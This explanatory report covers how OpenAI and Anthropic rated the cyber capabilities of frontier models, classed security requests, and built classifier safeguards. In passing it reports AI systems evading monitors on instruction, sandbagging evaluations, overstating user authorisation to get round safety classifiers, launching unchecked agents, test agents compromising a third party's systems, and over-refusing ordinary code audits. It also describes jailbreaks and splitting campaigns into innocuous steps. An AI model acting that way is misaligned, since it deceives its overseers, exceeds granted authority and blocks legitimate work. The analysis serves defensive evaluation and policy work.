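Less than a month later, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. OpenAI had applied the same standard of proof in February, one level lower. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on September 1 that, after further tests, the company believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

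ExploitBench is an automated test that measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model's memory of published flaws had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In another internal test, which used software similar to OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

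OpenAI's experts also tried Astra on real products in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 subagents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but did not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

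These experiments address the first condition for Critical most directly, since the model found new flaws and exploited them without guidance. Whether they cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular's tests broadened the evidence. On real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successes included finding new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in February.

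However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system, though both could be correct if the two companies meant different levels of protection by "hardened." OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and configurations, since some users might not have installed the fixes yet, but without those details outsiders can't determine whether the accounts conflict.

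Later evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the rating. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find a route they had not intended. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of its 12 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. This large difference is consistent with the ratings OpenAI had given the two models three months earlier, High for Sol and Critical for Astra.

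Zero Energy is also relevant to the second condition for Critical, which is attacking hardened targets when given a general goal. It is still a simulation of a well-reviewed network design, not a live network whose defenders are trying to remove the intruder. But it had no planted weaknesses, which were one of the main reasons to doubt the results of older tests.

### What the Critical rating required

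Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI may release a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, although Axios had described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra from August 7 if that work did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger protection for the model's files and constant monitoring for risky actions.

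Some restrictions on training stemmed from an earlier incident, in which agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It did not restart a large training run for future versions until August 28. The incident showed that a lab can cause harm with a capable model before any customer has used it, which is the danger the rules for development are meant to address.

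For the release, OpenAI considered the risks that people could misuse Astra for serious attacks and that Astra could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. It strengthened the refusals and monitoring, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Four outside companies then tried to get past the safeguards, but none found a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model past its restrictions) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and added protections against them.

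OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and recommended release, and the company's leadership made the decision. According to the public summary, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to try, and its written reasoning revealed less than Sol's, which weakened the case for release. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions in its other tests. Outsiders have only the summary to weigh these points, and they can check the evidence about Astra's capability more easily than the claim that its safeguards were good enough.

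OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), dated November 17, again includes evaluations for the Critical level. The model completed all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which gives no reason to think it is less capable than its predecessor.

### Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's lower tier

On September 1, the day OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. They are the same model, released to vetted users as Mythos 5.1 and to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Fable 5.1. Anthropic considered it the most capable model it had released for cyber tasks, yet placed it in Tier 1. It wrote that the model was "getting closer to Tier 2" and completing more tasks autonomously, but that "we have yet to see novel offensive capability". The rating does not cover Mythos 5.2, which followed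 in November.

Anthropic ran four capability tests with the safeguards off. In one, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of 250 attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the real browser's sandbox and other protections. OpenAI's experts had required Astra to escape a browser's sandbox as well.

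Another test used open-source programs, and the models got no clues about where the flaws were. Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of attempts, about the same as its two predecessors. It reached the highest grade, control over what the program did next, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. It had improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

Both labs also used ExploitBench, but their results are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a complete exploit in each uninterrupted attempt. Across these attempts and a second set, in which the software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early, it produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs (54%). OpenAI's 100% for Astra combined five attempts at each flaw, so one complete exploit in five attempts earned full marks. This difference in counting explains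 part of the gap between 54% and 100%, though Astra may well be the stronger model.

A larger problem is that Anthropic's four tests all end with an exploit. None requires the model to move through a network, keep its access and adapt when defenders respond, abilities that account for much of the difference between Tier 1 and Tier 2. The published scores are therefore consistent with Anthropic's rating but provide little direct evidence for it, so readers have to rely on the company's statement that it had not seen novel offensive capability.

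Anthropic added extra protections although its model was only at Tier 1, because it judged the test results strong enough to justify them. The public version blocks potentially harmful offensive work, and most products pass flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives the public no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. Both companies limited public access to advanced cyber work, so OpenAI's Critical model and Anthropic's Tier 1 model differed less in practice than their labels suggest.

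### What a rating leaves undecided

A capability rating applies to a whole model. A lab can use it to decide whether the model needs safeguards, but not whether to allow a particular port scan or a request to test a login page. Those decisions depend on authorisation, which a capability test does not measure.

Models with the same capability rating can have different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical capabilities and the same tier, but Anthropic blocks requests on one that it permits on the other because their users differ. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex, but reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

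A lab may also want a model to do the work that led to its rating. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a model trained to help security researchers find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this as defensive work within limits that the researchers set. The same ability would count towards a higher rating in a capability test.

The thresholds also concern a narrower kind of harm than the cases in the previous section. For its High safeguards, OpenAI studied sustained campaigns that could lead to espionage, disruption or very large financial losses. It distinguished these from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, stealing credentials, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI also prohibits this abuse, but a model can assist with it without reaching High. The 2025 extortion operation took place months before OpenAI treated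 any model as High. A lab that added protections only at a threshold would have had no special safeguards against some of the best-documented misuse.

OpenAI found that the most serious cyber risks are easier to assess by looking at a whole operation or campaign than at a single action. This applies to GTG-1002, where Anthropic thought each job looked legitimate by itself. Knowing that the model was capable enough to run the campaign would not have helped a reviewer recognise one of those jobs as part of it.

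Thresholds are still useful for deciding how much effort to put into safeguards. Monitoring every conversation, testing safeguards for weaknesses and investigating suspicious accounts are expensive, and mistaken blocks disrupt legitimate work. It makes sense to accept more expense and more mistaken blocks for a model that can attack hardened systems than for one that cannot. When OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, it rated them High and gave them the GPT-5.6 safeguards instead of Astra's, so models in the same family can have different levels of protection.

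### Weak tests and self-assessment

The tests behind these ratings become outdated quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because newer models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Both were among the tests it used to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High seven months earlier. New tests can have faults too. OpenAI used a public benchmark for finding flaws in browser engines, but the automatic grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added another agent to check.

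A low score can also be misleading. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or different software around the model might reveal abilities that the tests missed. Safety training can also hide a model's abilities by making it refuse the task. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by testing Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In one case, the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report the same behaviour in the cyber tests, but the finding matters for OpenAI's method because a failed test rules out a High rating only if the model performed as well as it could.

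The labs also choose the tests, run most of them and decide what the results mean. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits, it had each model judge whether its own successful exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic disclosed this, and the benchmark's creators had compared such judgements with experts' judgements, but a separate judge would be more convincing.

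Published results can also contain small errors. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.3-Codex shows GPT-5.2-Codex as the only earlier model to pass the stolen-credentials scenario, but the text below it names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead. The combined pass rates match the table. The mistake does not affect the decision, but an outside reviewer might have caught it.

A company has commercial reasons to avoid a high rating, since the required safeguards can delay a release and annoy customers. It may also benefit from a high rating, which advertises a powerful model. The decisions described here do not show a pattern of labs playing down their models' abilities. OpenAI chose the higher level without proof in February and slowed Astra's development on a suspicion in August. Anthropic chose the lower tier but added more safeguards than that tier required. Still, the definitions are loose enough that a less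 cautious company could have used the same evaluation results to defend different ratings.

Independent tests can reduce this dependence on the labs' judgement. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra before release and reported failures as well as successes, though OpenAI published the findings in its system card. AISI published its own results about three months after the public gained access to the model. It tested Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, so it could check OpenAI's assessment of the model's capability but not whether the safeguards would keep attackers from using that capability, which was the judgement the release depended on.

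## Sorting requests into allowed, restricted and forbidden

A lab that adds cyber safeguards to a model must decide which requests they should stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a set of classes for this purpose, and both sets lead to three broad treatments. The model does allowed work for anyone and refuses forbidden work. The lab permits restricted work only under extra conditions, such as checking who the user is.

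### OpenAI's three classes and Anthropic's four

OpenAI published its classes in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex and warned that the policy behind them might change. It uses them to train its models and monitors, and to choose accounts for human review. Anthropic published its classes in an account of Fable 5's safeguards after redeploying that model in mid-2026. They describe what the company intends its classifiers to block.

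| Class | What it covers | Examples | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that someone could misuse | Instructions, code or agent actions of this kind | Allowed |
| OpenAI, high-risk dual use | Advanced offensive work that stops short of doing damage | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by agents, high-scale scanning | Restricted |
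| OpenAI, harmful actions | Unauthorised or destructive actions on other people's systems | Working malware, credential theft, data exfiltration | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, benign | Defensive and IT work with little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, cloud administration, installing patches, incident response | Allowed |
| Anthropic, low-risk dual use | Work that tends towards defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Often allowed, though Anthropic blocks a large fraction |
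| Anthropic, high-risk dual use | Work that security professionals do daily but that imitates an attack | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving between machines in a network | Restricted |
| Anthropic, prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm | Ransomware, hiding from security software, exfiltration of stolen data | Forbidden |

OpenAI has no benign class. A first classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and only that content goes to a second system, which assigns a class. Routine programming should therefore pass without a label. Anthropic's benign class is mainly useful for counting mistakes, because Anthropic regards a block on benign work as a probable false positive. But it blocks some low-risk dual use on purpose, as part of its safety margin.

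The two companies also restrict work in different ways. OpenAI gave logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex monitored access to high-risk capabilities by default and required frequent users of those capabilities to verify their identity. It also trained the model to leave out high-risk details but otherwise answer as helpfully as possible, so users with default access might not get a full answer. Anthropic blocks high-risk dual use on Fable models and directs people who need it to other models through its Cyber Verification Program.

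An unverified Fable user may not notice any difference between restricted and forbidden work, because the classifiers are meant to block both. The difference matters when the user applies for verification. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic does not let people unlock prohibited uses through the verification program's self-service application. Anthropic also states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its Usage Policy.

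Anthropic and OpenAI classify some security work differently. Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering, or taking a malicious program apart to see how it works, as benign. OpenAI supports it through its trusted access program, which suggests that it considers at least some of this work high-risk. That program also supports research into how attackers evade detection, whereas Anthropic prohibits evasion. OpenAI counts credential theft on other people's systems as harmful, but Anthropic classes it as high-risk dual use because penetration testers imitate it.

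These differences may be smaller in practice. OpenAI may have been thinking of people who study evasion, and Anthropic of people who want code to carry it out. But a security team that switched from one company's agent to the other's could not assume that its usual work would still be allowed.

The classifiers for Anthropic's four classes also leave out fraud without malware, theft of cryptocurrency wallets, cheating in games and getting round website checks for bots. Anthropic does not consider all of these activities harmful, but other classifiers cover some of them, so a request outside the four classes is not automatically allowed.

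### The tests behind the classes

Anthropic's main test for prohibited use is whether a technique offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. The test works well for ransomware, which few defenders need to write, but less well for techniques that both sides use. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use evasion and exfiltration, and says it prohibits them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks. That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with its help page for Opus and Sonnet, which describes prohibited activities as having "little to no legitimate defensive application".

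Anthropic gives no measure of the two benefits, so outsiders can't check how they compare. For some entries, which benefit is larger depends almost entirely on the user. For example, the prohibited list includes "living off the land", which relies on tools that administrators use every day. A classifier that recognised only the tools would block a lot of administrative work.

Another test is whether people can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic classes a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can find them, and as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily do so. Anthropic applied this test after someone reported a technique for getting Fable 5 to do work that its safeguards normally blocked. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku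 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

The result of this comparison can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, Anthropic would have rated the jailbreak severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would give an attacker nothing new.

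The comparison is difficult for Anthropic to apply when deciding on a request, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it. The same request asking an agent to check a program for flaws may turn up simple mistakes or a flaw that only a top expert would have noticed. A classifier can examine the finding before the user sees it, but only after the model has found the flaw.

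The comparison can also miss harm that comes from speed and volume. A lab that asked only whether each technique was already available would find little to worry about in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026, where small groups used familiar techniques to do the work of teams. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives weight to whether a model "significantly accelerates domain experts", but its definition of high-risk vulnerability finding depends on whether other models can easily find the flaw. Labs also set the baseline for one another, because once one lab releases a model with a certain ability, the next can argue that its own model adds nothing.

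OpenAI relies more on who owns the target. Its definition of harmful actions applies to "3rd party systems", so it does not cover a developer who breaks into her own test server. But ownership is a poor guide to permission, since penetration testers work almost entirely on their clients' systems.

Ownership can also be divided. A company may own a database filled with its customers' records, and an employee's laptop usually belongs to the employer. Malware poses a different problem because someone can write it without naming a target. People can also do serious damage to their own systems. OpenAI warns that an instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to delete work the user wanted to keep. It addresses this through separate training because the agent is not attacking a third party.

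Authorisation comes closest to capturing the difference between a security test and an intrusion. OpenAI bans dual-use activity "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization", even when the user calls it testing or research. If a contract covers ten servers, for example, an agent that follows a connection to an eleventh has exceeded its authorisation, even if neither the tester nor the client intended any harm.

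This test is weak because a lab can rarely check the answer. In *CyberDualEval*, a single sentence about the user's purpose made one model much more willing to help with risky requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. In rare cases during internal use, Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reported that these cases, together with some in which the model launched other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

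Checking the user's identity helps with part of the problem. Approval for Anthropic's verification program normally covers only internal use, meaning security work on an organisation's own systems, and Anthropic requires a separate application for external use. Anthropic can learn from the application what kind of business the applicant runs, but not whether a particular client has agreed to a particular test. Someone with real permission can also have bad intentions. One ShinyHunters attacker, for example, claimed to have collected bug bounties from companies that he or she had extorted.

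The tests can conflict on the same request. Suppose a client pays a tester to find out whether an intruder could get past its security software. The tester has authorisation, but the target belongs to a third party and the technique favours attackers. Public tools may already do some of the work. OpenAI's trusted access program could allow this request, while Anthropic's list prohibits the evasion regardless of the contract.

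### Six everyday tasks in both schemes

Neither company has said where it places all six of the tasks below. "Listed" means the company names the activity in that class. "Inferred" means the placement is an interpretation of the company's definitions, and its classifiers may treat the task differently.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a leaked key | No cyber label, or low-risk dual use (inferred) | Benign (inferred) | The key belongs to somebody else |
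| Scanning one's own staging servers | Low-risk dual use (inferred) | Benign if the servers are internal, low-risk dual use if they are public (inferred) | The scan is very large, or the agent tries to break in |
| Backing up a database to the cloud | No cyber label, or low-risk dual use (inferred) | Benign (inferred) | The data's owner does not control the storage account |
| Installing a startup service | No cyber label, or low-risk dual use (inferred) | Benign (inferred) | The machine's owner has not agreed to it |
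| Patching a known flaw | Low-risk dual use (inferred) | Benign (listed) | The user also wants a working exploit |
| Testing a client's network | High-risk dual use (inferred) | High-risk dual use (listed) | The client has not agreed, or the test includes a prohibited technique |

Rotating a leaked key means cancelling it and replacing it, which fits Anthropic's entries for cloud administration and incident response. A careful developer may first ask the agent to check whether the old key still works. If the agent had found the key in a stranger's repository, the same check would mean using another person's credential. The task would then probably be forbidden at OpenAI, whose definition of harmful actions includes credential theft, but restricted at Anthropic, whose closest entry is under high-risk dual use.

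Anthropic includes scanning "publicly accessible systems" in its low-risk class and does not require the user to own them, so scanning a stranger's public server could fall in the same class as scanning one's own. OpenAI puts "high-scale scanning" in its high-risk class but gives no number, so a large company that scanned all its own servers might qualify. OpenAI also bans unauthorised dual-use activity. Because that ban concerns the user's conduct and the class depends on the content of the request, scanning someone else's server might break the ban even if the request belonged in the low-risk class.

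The database backup can move the furthest, from benign to prohibited. Anthropic's prohibited class includes moving stolen data from its owner's devices to devices outside the owner's control, and explicitly covers transfers through well-known cloud providers. A change in who controls the storage account can therefore make the task prohibited, even if the software and provider stay the same. The hardest cases involve insiders. An engineer who copies a customer database to her personal cloud account may be avoiding a storage limit or preparing to leave for a competitor, and her employer may object in both cases.

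A startup service is a program that a computer runs automatically when it starts. Developers install such services for databases, web servers and monitoring tools, and this counts as general IT work if they have the owner's permission. Intruders use similar programs to keep their access to a machine, a technique called persistence, which Anthropic lists under high-risk dual use. A service that secretly lets an outsider control the machine is a backdoor, which Anthropic prohibits and OpenAI would probably treat as malware. The purpose of the service therefore matters as well as the owner's consent. Sophos could not determine the purpose of a script that Cursor tried to place in a startup folder.

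Patching is the most clearly classified task, since Anthropic lists both fixing known flaws and installing patches as benign. But a developer may want to confirm that a patch works, and might do so by running an exploit before and after installing it. Anthropic classifies writing that exploit as high-risk dual use. OpenAI's classification depends on complexity, so a simple demonstration might remain low-risk. The classification of this task depends on the output the user requests, so Anthropic's classifiers should block the exploit on Fable even if the user owns the software and has every permission.

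A signed contract to test the client's network does not lower the request's class at either company, because both consider this work high-risk even when it is legitimate. Without the client's permission, the test would break OpenAI's rules, and any successful break-in would probably count as a harmful action. Anthropic's high-risk class includes gaining access by "unexpected or unauthorized means", so it covers both authorised and unauthorised break-ins. Anthropic still does not accept unauthorised ones, since its full Usage Policy applies even to verified users. A client may also request a prohibited technique. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding, are on Anthropic's prohibited list even if the client wants to know whether its own website could survive one.

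### Source code and compiled binaries

Anthropic has changed its rule on finding vulnerabilities since it released Fable 5, which shows how much the sorting of requests depends on the test used. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company released the model on June 9 with safeguards that sent flagged cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Under its written rule for Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. It meant to allow many simpler searches, but still blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests as a precaution.

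Users found the safeguards broader than that. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that Fable 5 redirected people who asked it to audit smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Joseph Delong, chief executive of Colossus Pay, complained that it "won't even look at my repo." Such audits are a normal precaution, because a flaw in the contract can let thieves take the money.

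Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed any user to search for vulnerabilities in source code. It extended this exception to Fable 5.1 on September 1. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still blocked searches in compiled binaries.

Programmers write source code, which is text they can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the computer. A company's own developers normally have the source code, but customers and outsiders who study its commercial programs often have only the binary. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that searching binaries for flaws is more often an offensive technique, while work on source code favours defenders. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in a binary.

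The new rule depends on what the user has supplied rather than how hard a flaw is to find, which makes it much easier to apply. A classifier can usually tell source code from a binary before the search starts, and the answer does not change when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic tested the rule on vulnerability-finding requests sampled from its traffic, which a language model sorted into source-code and binary requests. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the source-code work than Fable 5 had, and about as much as Opus 5 did at launch. Claude Sonnet 5, included for comparison, missed some of the binary requests.

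Access to source code is only a rough sign that someone is defending a system. Anyone can read open-source code, including people who want to attack the companies that use it. A hospital may have good reason to check a commercial program it bought but have only the binary. Anthropic also permits malware reverse engineering, which often involves examining binaries, so a classifier applying the rule must distinguish someone who takes a binary apart to learn what it does from someone looking for a flaw.

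Test results give the change some support. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, the model behind Fable 5.1 was better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws but not at finding them, and Anthropic still blocks the writing of exploits. But the rule on source code makes no exception for flaws that only the newest model could find, which Anthropic originally worried attackers might use before anyone fixed them.

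That concern became more pressing with the next version. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scans of the Firefox browser. A security firm that Anthropic did not name found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The original rule for Fable 5 would probably have withheld those bugs from the general public.

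It is unconfirmed whether Fable 5.2, the public version of this model, follows the rule on source code and binaries. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its cyber safeguards as strong, and Pogorelec lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the tasks they block. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic could have achieved this by applying the same rule more accurately or by allowing more kinds of work, so the figure does not show whether the rule still applies. The September rule for Fable 5.1 is the latest confirmed in Anthropic's documents.

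Anthropic has also tried controlling what users receive instead of what they may ask. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when people can get only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert, than when they can direct the model themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans a customer's code and tracks whether the customer fixes the problems it finds. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining the verification program. This suits developers who want a flaw fixed, but it is less useful to penetration testers, who need to show clients what an intruder could do.

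### Campaigns built from low-risk steps

Both schemes are easiest to apply to single requests, but OpenAI's main concern is the campaign, a long operation against one or more targets. OpenAI identifies the most serious operations by their persistence, coordination and depth, and notes that they often use custom tools and adapt as conditions change. AI contributes by reducing the people, time or money an attacker needs. A reviewer cannot observe any of this in one request to list the services on a server.

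OpenAI acknowledges the resulting weakness, which it calls "mosaic decomposition risk" and describes as under-studied. An attacker may be able to divide a complex campaign into many small steps that each count as low-risk dual use. The model would then help with each step, giving the attacker some of the benefit of a forbidden request without making one.

Suppose an intruder already controls a company's server and, using only a coding agent, carries out some of the six everyday tasks. Changing the server's keys would lock out its owners, and a scan would reveal the machines around it. A backup would copy the company's data, a startup service would preserve the intruder's access, and a patch would keep rival intruders out. An agent that knew only the current task could reasonably treat each of these as administration. Knowing who owns the server would change how it should judge all five, but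 the intruder has no reason to mention it.

A lab could restrict more of the small steps, but most people who ask for them are developers and administrators. It could also judge the steps together. OpenAI tracks each account's overall risk over time, so a series of low-risk requests can count for more than any one of them. Anthropic uses classifiers to decide whether to block a conversation, and it weighted their training data towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

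A lab can judge the steps together only if it can connect them. The GTG-1002 group passed its small jobs to separate instances of Claude, and the inexperienced hacker who breached 14 companies in 2026 used agents from two labs. Reviewing a longer period can also make innocent work look worse. Elastic examined several days of activity on a developer's Mac that looked suspicious, though he may only have been managing his own dashboard.

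### Disagreement about labels

The other weakness OpenAI admits is that experts can disagree about how to classify a request, even when they use the same definitions. OpenAI expects that training the experts and comparing their judgements will reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. The one-in-six disagreement rate among the *CyberDualEval* experts gives an idea of the scale.

The definitions leave room for experts to disagree. OpenAI separates its two dual-use classes partly with words such as "complex", "high-scale" and "hardened", but doesn't define any of them with a number. One expert may consider a scan of 500 addresses routine while another considers it large. Anthropic's long lists of examples reduce this problem for the activities they include, but they don't define when routine cloud administration becomes a security assessment.

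Disagreement also affects how a lab measures its safeguards, because recall and precision depend on correct labels. OpenAI had cybersecurity experts label its most difficult test cases by hand and compare their judgements. When outside testers reported content that the monitor should have blocked, OpenAI counted the report only if two experts agreed. This rule sensibly guards against mistaken reports, but it also excludes cases on which the experts were divided. The count of confirmed misses is therefore least informative about requests near the boundary between classes, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.

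Anthropic used a language model to decide whether sessions in one of its tests were purely defensive. A model can label far more sessions than a group of experts can, and it may apply the written policy more consistently, but it can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If the labelling model and the classifier both misclassify a type of request in the same way, the test will count the classifier's mistake as a correct decision.

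Labels can also become outdated when policies change. OpenAI revised its policy on high-risk and harmful content while it was testing the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, so some of its published results reflect an earlier version of the policy. At Anthropic, blocking a search for obscure flaws in source code was correct under the rule for Fable 5 but a false positive under the rule for Fable 5.1. An unchanged classifier would therefore have had lower precision in September than in July.

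## How trained refusals and classifiers detect misuse

A list of permitted and forbidden work is only useful if a lab can recognise each kind as requests arrive. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse harmful requests and also run classifiers on the models' inputs and outputs. OpenAI described its classifiers in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic described those for Fable 5.1 in September.

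To compare the two designs, suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out which programs on her company's staging servers are out of date. The agent scans the servers, reads the version numbers and lists the outdated programs. She then asks for a working exploit for one of them so she can convince her manager to pay for an upgrade.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and safety reasoner

In OpenAI's design, a fast topic classifier first checks whether the content relates to cybersecurity. If the developer had asked for a different button colour, the check would have ended there. A request to scan servers probably counts as cybersecurity, so it goes on to a "safety reasoner", a language model that reasons in written steps before answering. The reasoner assigns the content to one of OpenAI's risk classes, if any apply. It would probably class the scan as low-risk dual use, and the agent could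 carry on.

The monitoring covers prompts, tool calls and outputs. A tool call is the model's instruction to the surrounding software, such as to run a command or open a file. The system can therefore check the scanning command as well as the developer's request. This matters for agents because a short prompt can lead to hundreds of commands, which may reveal much more than the prompt did.

The request for an exploit goes through the same steps. If the reasoner classifies the exploit as complex enough to be high-risk dual use, OpenAI can stop the response or send the request to a less capable model.

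OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released in 2025 that reads a written policy and judges content against it. Such a model suits rules that depend on the meaning of a whole exchange. OpenAI's definition of high-risk work mentions "complex exploitation techniques" and "hardened systems", and a keyword filter could not detect either. If the reasoner also takes its policy as text, OpenAI can change a rule by editing that text, without collecting new examples and retraining the reasoner.

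OpenAI copied the two-part arrangement from the biological safeguards it introduced with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It is harder to apply to coding because much more of a coding agent's ordinary traffic has some connection with cybersecurity than with pathogens. Many programmers ask about passwords, servers and network errors.

### Anthropic's probe and trained classifier

Anthropic's first check is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input rather than the developer's words themselves. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of these numbers, then updates the list to account for the surrounding text. Some patterns in the numbers correspond to what the text is about.

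A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, engineers adjust the weights on labeled examples until the ones they want to catch score high and the others score low.

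The probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. The classifier examines the conversation, and Anthropic uses the results from both systems to decide whether to block it.

The developer's scan would probably reach the language-model classifier. It might then go through, though Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests as a safety margin. The exploit is a clearer case and would probably be blocked, even though her company owns the servers.

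OpenAI's first check, a topic classifier, only determines whether the reasoner examines the content, while Anthropic's first check, a probe, also contributes to the final decision. The probe may correct some of the language-model classifier's mistakes because it works from different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the design that the cyber classifiers follow, reports that combining probes with external classifiers made the system more robust and let it use less compute.

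Anthropic's description of the cyber safeguards gives no formula for combining the verdicts of the probe and the classifier. One simple method is to average their scores. If the probe gave a conversation 0.9 and the classifier gave it 0.4, the average would be 0.65, so a system with a threshold of 0.6 would block the conversation.

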